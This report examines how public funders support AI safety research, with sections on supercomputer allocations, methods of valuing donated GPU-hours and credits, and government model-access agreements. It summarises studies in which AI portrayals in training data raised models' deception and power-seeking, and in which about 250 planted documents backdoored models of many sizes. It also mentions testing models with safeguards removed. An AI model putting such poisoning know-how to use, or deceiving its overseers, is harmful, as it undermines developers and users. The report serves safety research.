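The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* gives ten examples of how the machine was used in its first year. Two are projects involving UK AISI, and both are safety research in the narrow sense.

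The first, by Geodesic Research with UK AISI, tested whether stories about dangerous AI make AI systems more dangerous. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including plenty of science fiction about machines that deceive or attack people. The team wrote artificial news, research articles and fiction that portrayed AI as good or bad, added them to the training text, and trained models from scratch on the result. Models trained on the bad portrayals were more inclined to deceive and to seek power. Good portrayals had the opposite effect, which was strong even when they were only 0.1% of the data. According to the university, OpenAI has since used the team's artificial datasets in its own experiments.

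UK AISI carried out the second project with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They studied how much malicious text an attacker would have to plant online to create a backdoor in a language model, and found that around 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes. An attacker who can publish a few hundred web pages might therefore be able to tamper with a very large model. Researchers had assumed that larger models, which learn from more text, would require proportionally more malicious text.

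Both projects needed a lot of computing because the researchers had to control the models' training data from the start. No amount of credit for using a finished model would have let them do that. For experiments like these, time on a public supercomputer may be worth more to a safety team than its price, since many university groups could not run them otherwise.

Neither description includes the number of GPU-hours the project used. The university does give figures for several of the other eight projects. A team that builds language models for Welsh, Gaelic and other British languages has used more than 500,000 GPU-hours, a study of human movement 180,000 and a financial forecasting project 50,000. Prima Mente had access to 1,000,000. Researchers who mapped air pollution needed eight GPUs for two days, or 384 GPU-hours. These figures vary too widely to indicate how much the two safety projects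 used.

Two safety stories out of ten don't show that safety accounts for a fifth of Isambard-AI's work, because the university, like NSF, chose which projects to publicise. University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports that McIntosh-Smith and Hindley both singled out the two safety projects, which suggests that the work is prominent but not that it is common.

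It is also unclear whose allocation the first project used. The university lists it under Geodesic Research with UK AISI, while the podcast's presenter describes both projects as the institute's own. If the hours came out of UK AISI's guaranteed time, adding them as a separate award to Geodesic would count them twice. If they came through another route, UK AISI's account would not include them.

### Safety computing outside AIRR

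Other schemes support safety research more explicitly, though with less computing power. The Alignment Project is an international fund, led by UK AISI, for research on making AI systems behave as people intend (alignment). It offers £5 million in Amazon cloud credits as well as grants, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The fund was set up for safety research, unlike AIRR's calls, so its safety projects don't have to be picked out from hundreds of others.

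Canada has joined the same project through CIFAR, a research organisation funded by the Canadian government, two provinces and private donors. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four new one-year awards of C$165,000, which CIFAR may extend for a second year. Each team also gets "specialized compute resources" and expert support. Brooks doesn't say how much computing this is, who provides it or what it is worth.

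The C$1 million in the title doesn't fill the gap. Four awards of C$165,000 come to C$660,000 for one year and C$1.32 million for two, and neither total matches it. It might cover a second year for only some of the projects, or it might include an amount for computing. The computing could also come from the Alignment Project's Amazon credits, in which case a tally of both schemes would count it twice.

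The recipients here are at least easy to identify. Zhijing Jin, at the University of Toronto, will use game theory to look for guarantees about how groups of AI systems behave. Linglong Kong, at the University of Alberta, is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that has started to pursue the wrong goals. Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, wants to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests. All three projects are safety research in the narrow sense.

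The fourth project is harder to classify. Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, plans to use simulated data from particle physics to study how AI systems learn and how their performance changes with scale. Because he knows exactly how the data was generated, he can check whether a model has learned the underlying pattern. The work could help safety researchers predict what a model will do, but it could equally help developers build more capable models. There are four safety projects by the funder's label, but there might be three judging by the project descriptions.

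The table compares what each scheme offers with what it has published about safety.

| Scheme | Unit of award | Safety allocation published? |
|---|---|---|
| AIRR researcher call, June 2025 | Time on Isambard-AI for short projects | None set aside; safety not a priority area |
| AIRR AI for Science | 200,000 to 1,000,000 GPU-hours | None set aside; safety not a priority area |
| AIRR AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1,400,000 GPU-hours | None set aside; safety not a priority area |
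| AIRR Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | None set aside, but safety projects can apply |
| Sovereign AI | Up to 1,000,000 GPU-hours per company | None set aside; "trust & assurance" is a focus area |
| UK AISI's guaranteed time on AIRR | Not stated | Yes, but without hours or a share |
| Alignment Project | Amazon cloud credits | Yes, £5 million |
| CIFAR's alignment awards | Computing of unstated size, plus C$165,000 a year | Four named projects, but no figure for the computing |

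## What is an hour of donated computing worth in money?

The value of a donated hour depends on whether a tally is meant to show what researchers saved, what the provider spent or what the provider gave up. The invented project's 100,000 GPU-hours come to about $27,000 if only the extra electricity counts, and about $353,000 at advertised rental prices. Before choosing a price, one has to convert hours on fast and slow machines to the same unit.

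### Converting between machines

CSET, which put the capacity of NAIRR's first computers at about 5,000 H100 chips, also estimated how much of that capacity had gone to AI projects by mid-2024. It measured speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), where an operation is a single calculation such as a multiplication. For each machine, it used this formula:

operations = (peak speed ÷ number of GPUs or nodes) × hours allocated × 3,600

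The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Manufacturers quote speeds at different levels of numerical precision, so CSET restated them all at half precision, which uses 16 bits for each number.

The allocations came to about 3.3 million GPU- or node-hours and 3.2 yottaFLOPs, which is 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. CSET's equivalence between NAIRR and 5,000 H100s makes it possible to restate this in H100-hours:

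1. 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second ÷ 5,000 chips = 7.54 × 10¹⁴ per chip
2. 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations ÷ 7.54 × 10¹⁴ = 4.24 × 10⁹ seconds
3. 4.24 × 10⁹ seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 1.2 million H100-hours

According to NSF, Voltage Park later promised a million H100-hours. That is therefore almost as much computing as AI projects had been due to receive on all of NAIRR's original systems.

CSET's figures also give a rough rate for converting each machine's GPU-hours into H100-hours. The Summit supercomputer had 87.5% of the total capacity and about 27,500 GPUs, so one of its GPU-hours equaled about 0.16 H100-hours. Delta had 4% of the capacity and just over 800 GPUs, so its rate was about 0.25. At that rate, the 50,000 GPU-hours that went to New York University's vision project equaled about 12,500 H100-hours. Adding them to Voltage Park's hours without converting them would overstate them fourfold.

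The total of 1.2 million H100-hours is approximate. CSET left out 750,000 of the 3.3 million hours because NAIRR had not assigned them to a particular machine. If those hours were as productive on average as the rest, they would add about 350,000 H100-hours and bring the total to roughly 1.5 million.

Using peak speed is another weakness of the conversion, because real programs hardly ever reach it. This distorts the comparison with the H100 when machines fall short by different proportions. Several of NAIRR's first machines were general-purpose supercomputers, and CSET notes that their specialised designs can make large AI jobs harder to run. Frontera, for example, had over 17,000 ordinary processors and only 360 GPUs. The conversion probably overvalues such machines, and it may undervalue the two systems built specifically for AI, whose raw speed doesn't reflect how well their hardware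 and software suit the work.

CSET also assumed that every machine had enough memory. A model has to fit in memory before speed makes any difference, so a team with a very large model might be unable to replace one H100-hour with six hours on an older chip.

Another way to convert hours is by price. In August 2026, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, AWS's list of rates for GPUs reserved in advance, priced the H100 at $5.191 an hour in most US regions and the older A100 at $1.475, so an A100-hour was worth 0.28 H100-hours. A different A100 machine cost $2.214 per GPU an hour, which gives 0.43. The team in Michael and Middelkoop's sample request, whose model trained twice as fast on the H100, would have used 0.5, based on speed. Depending on the rate, 100,000 A100-hours could count as 28,000, 43,000 or 50,000 H100-hours. A speed test on the team's own code is the best guide for a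 single project, but a programme with hundreds of projects will have to use a standard rate and publish it.

### List price

List price, the public on-demand price before any discount, is the easiest to look up. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* uses it to estimate what researchers would have paid to rent the computing time they got from one of the university's clusters. For the year to date, the estimate is $2.7 million for 810,100 GPU-hours, or about $3.33 per GPU-hour.

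The university's records show that a job used a GPU but not which model, so it prices every hour at the average rate for the chips installed at the time. It thinks the resulting estimate is probably too low, because researchers compete hardest for the newest and most expensive chips. The estimate also leaves out charges for moving data, which the university says dominate real cloud bills for research.

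Other problems make the figure too high. Nobody who needed 810,100 hours would pay the on-demand rate for all of them. They would negotiate a discount, use cheaper capacity that the provider can withdraw at short notice, or redesign their experiments. The university therefore warns against reading the $2.7 million as a saving that would appear in any budget.

List prices also vary widely for the same chip. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a vendor's compilation, lists H100s at prices from $1.38 an hour at small providers to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies. At those prices, Voltage Park's gift would be worth between $1.4 million and $12.3 million. If a donor publishes a price for the service it is giving away, that is the natural one to use, but a public supercomputer such as Isambard-AI has no commercial list price.

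A median is a reasonable substitute. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a provisional median of $3.53 an hour for the week of 12 October, based on 36 advertised rates from 34 providers. At that price, the invented project's computing time is worth $353,000, more than its cash grant. This assumes an hour on the project's machine is worth the same as an hour on an H100.

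### Negotiated market price

Most large buyers of computing sign contracts at negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) presents an index of one-year H100 contract prices based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud providers, which the firm checks against actual deals. It argues that advertised prices are a poor guide to what people pay. Providers often leave their on-demand price unchanged for months while demand rises and falls, then change it all at once.

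The discounts can be large. In April 2026, Holori's *AWS p5.4xlarge Price* listed Amazon's on-demand price for one H100 at $6.88 an hour. A customer who committed to a year could get the same machine for $4.33 an hour, 37% less.

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals from specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes. At that rate, the invented project's hours are worth $274,000. The index is 22% below the $3.53 median for advertised rates, but EconoTimes warns that the two measures use different data and periods, so the gap isn't a reliable estimate of the usual discount.

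Market prices can also change quickly. One-year H100 contracts cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Over those five months the market value of a million H100-hours rose from $1.7 million to $2.35 million, although the hours were no more useful to researchers. AWS's reserved rate rose from $3.93 in March 2025 to $5.19 in August 2026, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists it as $5.97. An Indian cloud provider quoted in Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* says customers who renew one-year H100 contracts now pay 50% to 70% more.

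Price changes are a serious problem for a tally that covers several years. If it values each year's hours at that year's price, support for safety research will appear to grow whenever chips are scarce. Using one year's price throughout avoids this, but the results no longer match what anyone would have paid at the time. Publishing the hours next to the dollars is safest, because readers can then apply another price. Prices should become easier to find now that S&P Global Energy has introduced daily US price assessments for the H100 and three newer chips.

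The size and timing of a job affect its price too. The invented project could run on eleven GPUs for a year or on all of Isambard-AI for 18 hours. A one-year contract price suits the first plan, but the second may have no market price because few companies would rent out more than 5,000 GPUs for less than a day. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out.

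### Full cost

A government that owns a supercomputer doesn't pay the market price for each hour. It pays for the machine, the building, the electricity and the staff. Full cost spreads those payments over the hours the machine delivers:

c = (K/L + O) / (N × 8,760 × u)

Here c is the cost of one GPU-hour, K the purchase cost, L the machine's life in years and O the yearly running cost. N is the number of GPUs, 8,760 the number of hours in a year, and u the utilisation, meaning the fraction of those hours that projects use.

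For Isambard-AI, K is £225 million and N is 5,448. A five-year life matches the research period its grant covers. *Evaluating Return on Investment for Cyberinfrastructure Using the International Integrated Reporting Framework* (Snapp-Childs, Hart and colleagues, 2024) also uses a life of 60 months for the newest machines in XSEDE, a group of American research supercomputers that NSF funded until 2022. Utilisation of 85% is an assumption that allows for hours lost to maintenance and gaps between jobs.

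O is harder to pin down because the Isambard-AI grant covers running costs as well as hardware. If the £225 million already includes five years of these costs, adding them again would count them twice. O is then zero, and the calculation is:

£45 million ÷ (5,448 × 8,760 × 0.85) = £45 million ÷ 40.6 million hours = £1.11 per GPU-hour

If the £225 million covers only the purchase, O has to be added. Assuming O is 10% of the purchase price each year, or £22.5 million, the result is £1.66 an hour. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound, the two estimates are about $1.50 and $2.25 an hour, so the invented project's hours are worth between $150,000 and $225,000.

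The result depends heavily on utilisation. If projects used only half the available hours, the lower estimate would rise from £1.11 to £1.89. An underused machine therefore makes each project look more generously supported, even though the researchers get nothing extra. Anyone who uses this formula should report unused hours separately instead of spreading their cost over the projects that ran.

The machine's lifespan matters less, since a sixth year would reduce the higher estimate only from £1.66 to £1.48. Chips may also hold their value for longer than accountants expect. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an analysis by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, which found that rents for every GPU it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than they would be if value fell evenly to zero over six years. But those rents reflect a shortage that may not last.

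Public computing is usually cheaper than commercial computing. Snapp-Childs and colleagues found that XSEDE provided its services for between a third and a half of what commercial suppliers would have charged. The estimates for Isambard-AI are similar or somewhat higher, at 42% to 64% of the $3.53 median list price. The formula leaves out interest on the upfront spending. Including it would narrow the gap with commercial prices, since cloud companies have to recover their borrowing costs.

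Full cost is the more practical measure for a tally of public spending, because multiplying it by all the hours delivered gives the amount the government spent. At the $3.53 list price, a year of Isambard-AI's hours would be worth about $143 million, but on the assumptions above the machine costs between $61 million and $91 million a year. A tally at list price would therefore overstate the government's spending by tens of millions of dollars.

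### Marginal cost and opportunity cost

Marginal cost is the extra cost of supplying one more hour. The government has already bought Isambard-AI and hired its staff, so an extra hour on a GPU that would otherwise sit idle costs little more than the electricity. Suppose that a busy GPU, including its share of cooling and other equipment, draws one kilowatt more than an idle one, and that electricity costs £0.20 per kilowatt-hour. The marginal cost is £0.20 ($0.27) per hour, and the invented project costs $27,000.

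Marginal cost is useful for deciding whether to let one more team use a machine with spare capacity. It's a poor basis for a national total because it leaves out the purchase of the machine. If the accounts valued every user's hours at $0.27, they would omit most of the £225 million.

On a full machine, even the electricity isn't really an extra cost, since another team's job would have used it. The cost of supporting a safety project is then the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same hours.

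For a commercial donor, the best other use of computing time is usually to sell it. SemiAnalysis describes how cloud companies had spare GPUs before late 2025 and competed to fill them, so a company that gave away idle hours lost little revenue. In November 2025, Nvidia's finance chief said cloud providers were using all the Nvidia computing they had, according to the Chinese-language ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. By early 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. In such a market, a company that gives an hour to researchers gives up roughly the market price. A gift can therefore cost the donor much more when a researcher uses it than it would have when the company promised it.

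The opportunity cost may exceed the list price during a shortage. If a provider advertises H100s at $3.53 an hour but has none available, some customers would presumably pay more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026. An hour Nebius gave away in late September was probably already worth more than $3.85.

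Hours on public machines are harder to value because operators mostly allocate them instead of selling them. If a deception study displaces a cancer study, the opportunity cost is whatever the cancer study would have achieved, which no one knows. A workable substitute is the cost of renting replacement hours for the displaced project. At $2.74 per hour, that is $274,000 for the invented project. If the hours would otherwise have been idle, the opportunity cost is zero.

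### The invented project at five prices

| Price | Per GPU-hour | 100,000 GPU-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $3.53 | $353,000 | Median advertised H100 rate, October 2026 |
| Negotiated market price | $2.74 | $274,000 | Completed H100 rentals, October 2026 |
| Full cost | $1.50 to $2.25 | $150,000 to $225,000 | Isambard-AI over five years, with assumed 85% utilisation |
| Marginal cost | $0.27 | $27,000 | Assumed electricity use and price |
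| Opportunity cost | $0 to $2.74 | $0 to $274,000 | Idle machine, or full machine with rented replacement hours |

If the computing time were added to the team's $300,000 cash grant, it would make up 8% of the total when valued at marginal cost and 54% at list price. Someone could therefore choose a price that made a government seem to rely heavily on in-kind support or to give hardly any.

These figures also don't show what the hours are worth to the team. If the researchers had been billed $274,000, they might have run a smaller experiment or used a smaller model. If a team would have paid only $50,000 for the computing, the donation is worth $50,000 to them, however much it cost to provide. The hours can also be worth more than they cost to provide when an experiment depends on a large public machine, as with the two safety projects on Isambard-AI.

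### What US grant rules allow

The US government has rules for valuing donated goods and services that count toward cost sharing, the part of a federally funded project's costs that the federal government doesn't pay. A university can sometimes cover its part with goods or services donated by a company. The rules are in section 200.306 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which eCFR's *Cost sharing* reproduces as it stood in August 2026.

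The section doesn't mention computing time or cloud credits. Its closest category is loaned equipment, whose value "must not exceed its fair rental value". This suggests using the negotiated market price, or at least a price customers actually pay. If a company advertises an H100 at $6.88 an hour but rents most of them for $4.33, a university would have trouble defending the higher figure. The university must also document the value and, as far as feasible, support it with the same methods it uses for its own accounts.

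If the company gives the university the machine instead of lending it, and the award supports research rather than equipment purchases, the university can normally count only depreciation, the machine's yearly loss of value. That is close to the K/L part of the full-cost formula. The terms of an award can allow the full market value instead. So the same GPU may count at its rental value when a company lends it and at a lower figure when the company gives it away.

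Under a separate rule for staff time, when a company lends an employee, the university counts that person's regular pay plus reasonable benefits and overheads, as long as the work uses the skills the employee is normally paid for. An engineer who helps a safety team fix its training code would count at an engineer's pay. Snapp-Childs and colleagues used a looser method to value the help XSEDE received from "Campus Champions", university employees who supported its users. They assumed that 567 people spent 5% of their time on this for six years, at two-thirds of the cost of XSEDE's own staff, and arrived at $17.4 million. That is sensible for a study, but a university claiming its part as cost sharing would need records of the hours and the actual salaries.

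Two of the conditions affect how useful these rules are for a tally. A contribution can count towards only one federal award, which protects against double counting. It also can't be something the federal government has paid for under another award, unless a law specifically allows it. Hours on Delta, which NSF funded, would therefore not normally count as cost sharing, while hours from Voltage Park could. This second condition stops universities from matching federal money with more federal money, but a tally of public support needs to include hours on government-funded machines.

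The rules also help explain why so few valuations exist. Agencies don't expect research grant applicants to volunteer cost sharing, and generally can't consider it when judging proposals. A safety team that gets free GPU-hours therefore has little reason to work out what they are worth. It also can't charge their value to a federal grant, according to the 2014 wording of a related section reproduced by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service.

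### Valuing the results instead

Snapp-Childs and colleagues also tried to value what researchers produced with XSEDE's computers, to see whether the benefits to society exceeded the cost to the federal government. That cost was $308.5 million from September 2016 to August 2022. About $131 million paid for central services such as training, support and security, and the rest paid for the machines.

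The team counted every product it could measure, from papers and patents to trained students, and multiplied each count by a value per unit. These are the main items:

| Product | How the study valued it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Grants won by researchers who used XSEDE | 58% of $4.5 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Protection of the environment | A $1 billion investment by California that drew on XSEDE research; more in the high estimate | $1 billion to over $10 billion |
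| Lives saved | $1 million each, for up to 10,000 lives or more | $0 to over $10 billion |
| Students trained on supercomputers | 10% of a typical starting salary | $56 million |
| 11,233 peer-reviewed papers | $1,475 each, a typical fee for open-access publication | $17 million |

With no lives saved, the total is $3.7 billion. Adding 1,000 lives brings it to $4.7 billion, and the high estimates for lives and the environment bring it to $22.7 billion or more. (One of the study's tables gives the highest total as $12.7 billion, but the parts add up to $22.7 billion.)

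The largest figures have the weakest connection to XSEDE. To estimate lives saved in the pandemic, the team compared Virginia with five neighbouring states and found that it had 1,803 fewer deaths in 2020 than it would have had at their average rate. Researchers who used XSEDE had advised Virginia's health department, but many other things could explain the difference. The team also attributed 234 saved lives to better tornado forecasts because average yearly deaths had fallen from 84 to 45. The team acknowledges that XSEDE was only one of many contributors and that its share of the credit can't be calculated directly.

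So the team worked backwards and asked how much credit XSEDE would need for the benefits to equal the cost. XSEDE alone was responsible for products worth $72.6 million, which leaves $235.9 million of its cost to recover from products it shared with others. In the most cautious version, those shared products are worth $3.63 billion:

$235.9 million ÷ $3,629 million = 6.5%

In the most generous version, the required share falls to 1.04%. Snapp-Childs and colleagues find these percentages plausible, partly because 63% of lead researchers with federal funding said they could not have completed their work without XSEDE. This is a fair argument that the programme was probably worth its cost. But the percentages are only how much credit XSEDE would need to break even, not how much it deserves, so they can't be used to work out the value of its contribution.

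The largest item in the study's cautious version is $2.6 billion in grants that researchers won. Many of those grants would already be in the databases that a tally of cash support starts from, so adding the value of XSEDE's results to the tally would count them twice, once as cash and again as a product of computing time.

The same mistake arises when several contributors share credit for one result. Snapp-Childs and colleagues give the example of a researcher who needs both a scientific instrument and a supercomputer. When each operator asks whether the result depended on its facility, the researcher truthfully answers yes to both. If both operators then claim the result's full value, they count it twice. The backdoor study on Isambard-AI had at least four contributors (UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the university that runs the machine), and each could truthfully say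 that the study depended on its contribution.

Counting the value of results would also produce a figure far larger than any other entry in a tally. The study's totals of $4.7 billion to $22.7 billion are about 15 to 74 times what XSEDE cost. Applying those ratios to the lower full-cost estimate for the invented project would turn $150,000 of computing time into $2.3 million to $11 million of support before the team had run any experiments.

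## How should model access arranged by governments be counted?

A GPU-hour nearly always has a market price, but access to an unreleased or restricted AI model has none. Credits for a model on public sale have a price, though they probably cost the company less than their face value. Who receives the access also matters, because most of the agreements governments have announced are for their own staff, and the announcements offer no way for a university researcher to apply.

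### Access for government staff

The US AI Safety Institute, now US CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement sets out how the institute will receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce the risks of their models, and to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with UK AISI. The announcement doesn't mention access for universities or other outside researchers.

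US CAISI has since signed up more companies, but the access still goes to the government. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, where most university researchers couldn't work.

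All of this is voluntary, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted at the time that US CAISI had no permanent legal standing. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Two months later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently US CAISI under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Anyone counting this access as support for research would need to know who chooses the tests and what they are for.

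UK AISI's access works in much the same way. Developers let the institute test their models before release under voluntary agreements. Its website announces a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. In a September 2026 letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute referred to its "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers". Outside researchers can read what UK AISI publishes about its tests, but this doesn't let them run their own experiments.

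A tally of support for outside researchers should therefore exclude these agreements, but one covering all publicly supported safety research could include them, because scientists at a government institute also do research.

### Access for outside researchers

NAIRR is the clearest case of a government programme that passes model access on to outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their contributions to particular subjects, but some other companies don't. According to NSF's listing, Groq, which runs language models on its own specialised chips, offers access to up to ten research teams. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, offers 100 computing grants for evaluating, running and fine-tuning models.

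Microsoft offers the widest choice. According to the company, NAIRR researchers can use OpenAI's models and more than a thousand others through its Azure cloud, except those that require a purchase through Azure's marketplace. NSF describes the contribution as $20 million in Azure credits "along with access to leading-edge models", which leaves it unclear whether queries to those models use up the credits. If they do, giving the model access a separate value would count the same money twice.

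| Arrangement | Who may use it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| US CAISI's agreements | US CAISI, with evaluators from across government | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards |
| UK AISI's agreements | UK AISI | Models before release |
| OpenAI's NAIRR credits | Researchers on safety, evaluations or societal impacts | Queries to OpenAI's models |
| Microsoft's NAIRR contribution | NAIRR researchers in any field | OpenAI's models and most of the Azure catalogue |
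| Anthropic's NAIRR contribution | Ten climate change researchers | Queries to Claude |

These are all commitments, which establish that outside safety researchers may apply for model access but not how much access those researchers have received. Michael and Middelkoop's sample request for GPT-4o shows that NAIRR expected such applications. NAIRR's public list of projects could show which applications succeeded, but not how much of its credit each team has spent.

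The UK's Alignment Project offers outside safety researchers £5 million in Amazon credits. Those credits pay for cloud services, which are different from permission to examine an unreleased model.

### What each depth of access allows

A researcher with ordinary query access sends text to a model and studies its replies. That is enough to measure how often the model gives misleading answers, or to test whether its behaviour changes when it appears to be being watched. Other teams can check the results by buying the same access.

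Companies usually limit how many queries a customer can send, and a higher limit helps researchers to find rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000. A team that can run only 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing the failure even once. The number of conversations *n* needed for a 95% chance is given by:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.95

Here *p* is the probability of failure in each conversation. When *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*, so the team needs roughly 30,000 conversations. Without a higher limit, the team might be unable to do the study however much money it had.

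Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Researchers use it to find out whether a model has abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal, and whether its good behaviour survives more training. Fine-tuning has been an issue since at least GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post about the non-profit evaluator METR, quotes a statement on the tests that ARC, the organisation METR grew out of, ran on that model. According to the statement, ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's risky capabilities.

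Some researchers need a model's internal activations, the numerical values it computes while producing a reply, which no number of ordinary queries would give them. The hypothetical team that studies deception could look for patterns in those values that appear when a model's answer contradicts the facts it was given. If the patterns were reliable, an observer might be able to detect deception without knowing the right answer.

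Testing a model with fewer safeguards helps to separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent. When a finished product refuses a dangerous request, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not how much harm the model could do if they failed. NIST reports that, for this reason, developers frequently provide US CAISI with models whose safeguards are reduced or removed.

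Pre-release access mostly changes when evaluators can test a model, which lets them report a problem while the company can still fix it or postpone the launch. But they may be able to send the new model only ordinary queries, while a university team with an older open model can examine every activation. A record of model access therefore needs separate entries for the depth and date of access.

### Credits for a model on public sale

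Suppose a company donates $1 million in credits, and answering queries costs it 40% of what it charges (a figure assumed for illustration). If researchers spend all the credits and would not have bought any of the queries themselves, the donation costs the company $400,000.

The cost is different if some credits go unused, or if they replace queries that researchers would have paid for. In the second case the company loses the full price. The general formula is:

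cost = F × u × [d + (1 − d) × m]

F is the face value of the credits, u is the share of them that researchers use, d is the share of the resulting queries that researchers would otherwise have bought, and m is the cost of answering a query as a share of its price.

| Share used | Share researchers would have bought | Cost to the company of $1 million in credits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $400,000 |
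| 60% | 0% | $240,000 |
| 100% | 25% | $550,000 |
| 60% | 25% | $330,000 |

The result depends on the assumption that answering queries costs 40% of the price. At 20% or 60%, the figure in the first row would be $200,000 or $600,000. Most of the gap between these costs and the $1 million face value is the company's usual margin, which it would not have earned from researchers who couldn't afford to pay.

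For the invented project, the $20,000 in credits would cost the company $8,000 if the team spent them all and would not otherwise have bought any. Valuing the credits at that cost reduces their share of the project's combined cash and credits from 6% to under 3%.

Falling token prices cause a separate problem for any tally that covers several years. At the prices and mix of tokens in Michael and Middelkoop's sample request, a million tokens cost $11 on average, so $1 million would buy about 91 billion tokens. The table assumes, for illustration, that the price halves every year.

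| Year | Average price per million tokens | Tokens that $1 million buys | Price of 91 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11.00 | 91 billion | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | $5.50 | 182 billion | $500,000 |
| 3 | $2.75 | 364 billion | $250,000 |

If a company gave $1 million in credits every year, a tally in dollars would stay level, although researchers could send four times as many queries by the third year. If it gave 91 billion tokens every year instead, the tally would fall by three quarters over the same period, although researchers would receive the same service.

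Counting tokens alone wouldn't solve this, because a newer model may be far more capable and may also produce many more tokens before it reaches an answer. The safest record includes the face value, the number of tokens, the name of the model and the date of use. The date matters particularly for OpenAI's NAIRR credits, which the company promised in January 2024, because a team that spent its share two years later could probably do more with it.

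### Models without a market price

In September 2026, OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to a small group of testers. Valuing the testers' queries at the public version's price would give a rough figure for the computing involved, but it would leave out the value of the capabilities that other customers couldn't buy. Those capabilities are the reason a safety researcher would want this access.

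Other ways of valuing the access are no better. Someone could ask the testers what they would have been willing to pay, but a security company might name a huge sum and a university team almost nothing for the same access. Counting the cost of building an equivalent model would give an even larger figure, because it would credit a few researchers with the entire development budget of an advanced AI system they used for a few weeks.

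The only cost of pre-release access that the public can hope to observe is what the government spends to arrange it. This includes paying officials to negotiate the agreements and lawyers to review them, and providing secure computers for the tests. If UK AISI spent an illustrative 2% of its £66 million annual funding on this, the cost would be £1.32 million. That money is already part of the institute's budget, so adding it as in-kind support to a tally that includes the budget as cash would count it twice.

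The cost of arranging access can also be a misleading measure because it can rise in a year when the access gets worse. Arranging access takes little effort when a company hands over its models willingly, but if the company or its government hesitates, officials may spend weeks negotiating and get less in the end.

### A publicly funded substitute

The National Deep Inference Fabric, Northeastern University's service for studying models' internal computations, offers a way to estimate the cost of at least one level of access. It works with open models, whose developers have published the numerical values needed to run them. NSF pays for the service, so the size of the award is public, unlike a company's costs. According to NSF, the fabric also uses NAIRR resources and DeltaAI, a computing cluster at NCSA in Illinois.

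The public cost of supporting one project through the fabric would be:

cost per project = (G/L + H × c) / P

G is the award, L is the number of years it covers, H is the number of GPU-hours the fabric uses each year, c is the full cost of a GPU-hour, and P is the number of projects the fabric serves each year. A tally that already lists the hours on NAIRR and DeltaAI should leave out H × c. This average would hide large differences between projects, but it would be based on money the public had actually spent.

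The result could serve as an upper limit on the value of some brokered access. If a team could do its study equally well on an open model, access to the internals of a company's model is worth no more to the team than the cost of using the open one. This might apply to research on recognising deception from a model's activations, at least in its early stages.

An open model doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular company's next release is dangerous. Open models also tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, although the gap is shrinking. UK AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A six-month delay may not matter much to a team developing a new method, but it would defeat the purpose of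 testing a model before its release.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A count of public support should leave out this access because it comes from private commitments, even if the evaluators see more than the users of any government scheme.

Anthropic started first, in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic gives less access to SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing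 one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

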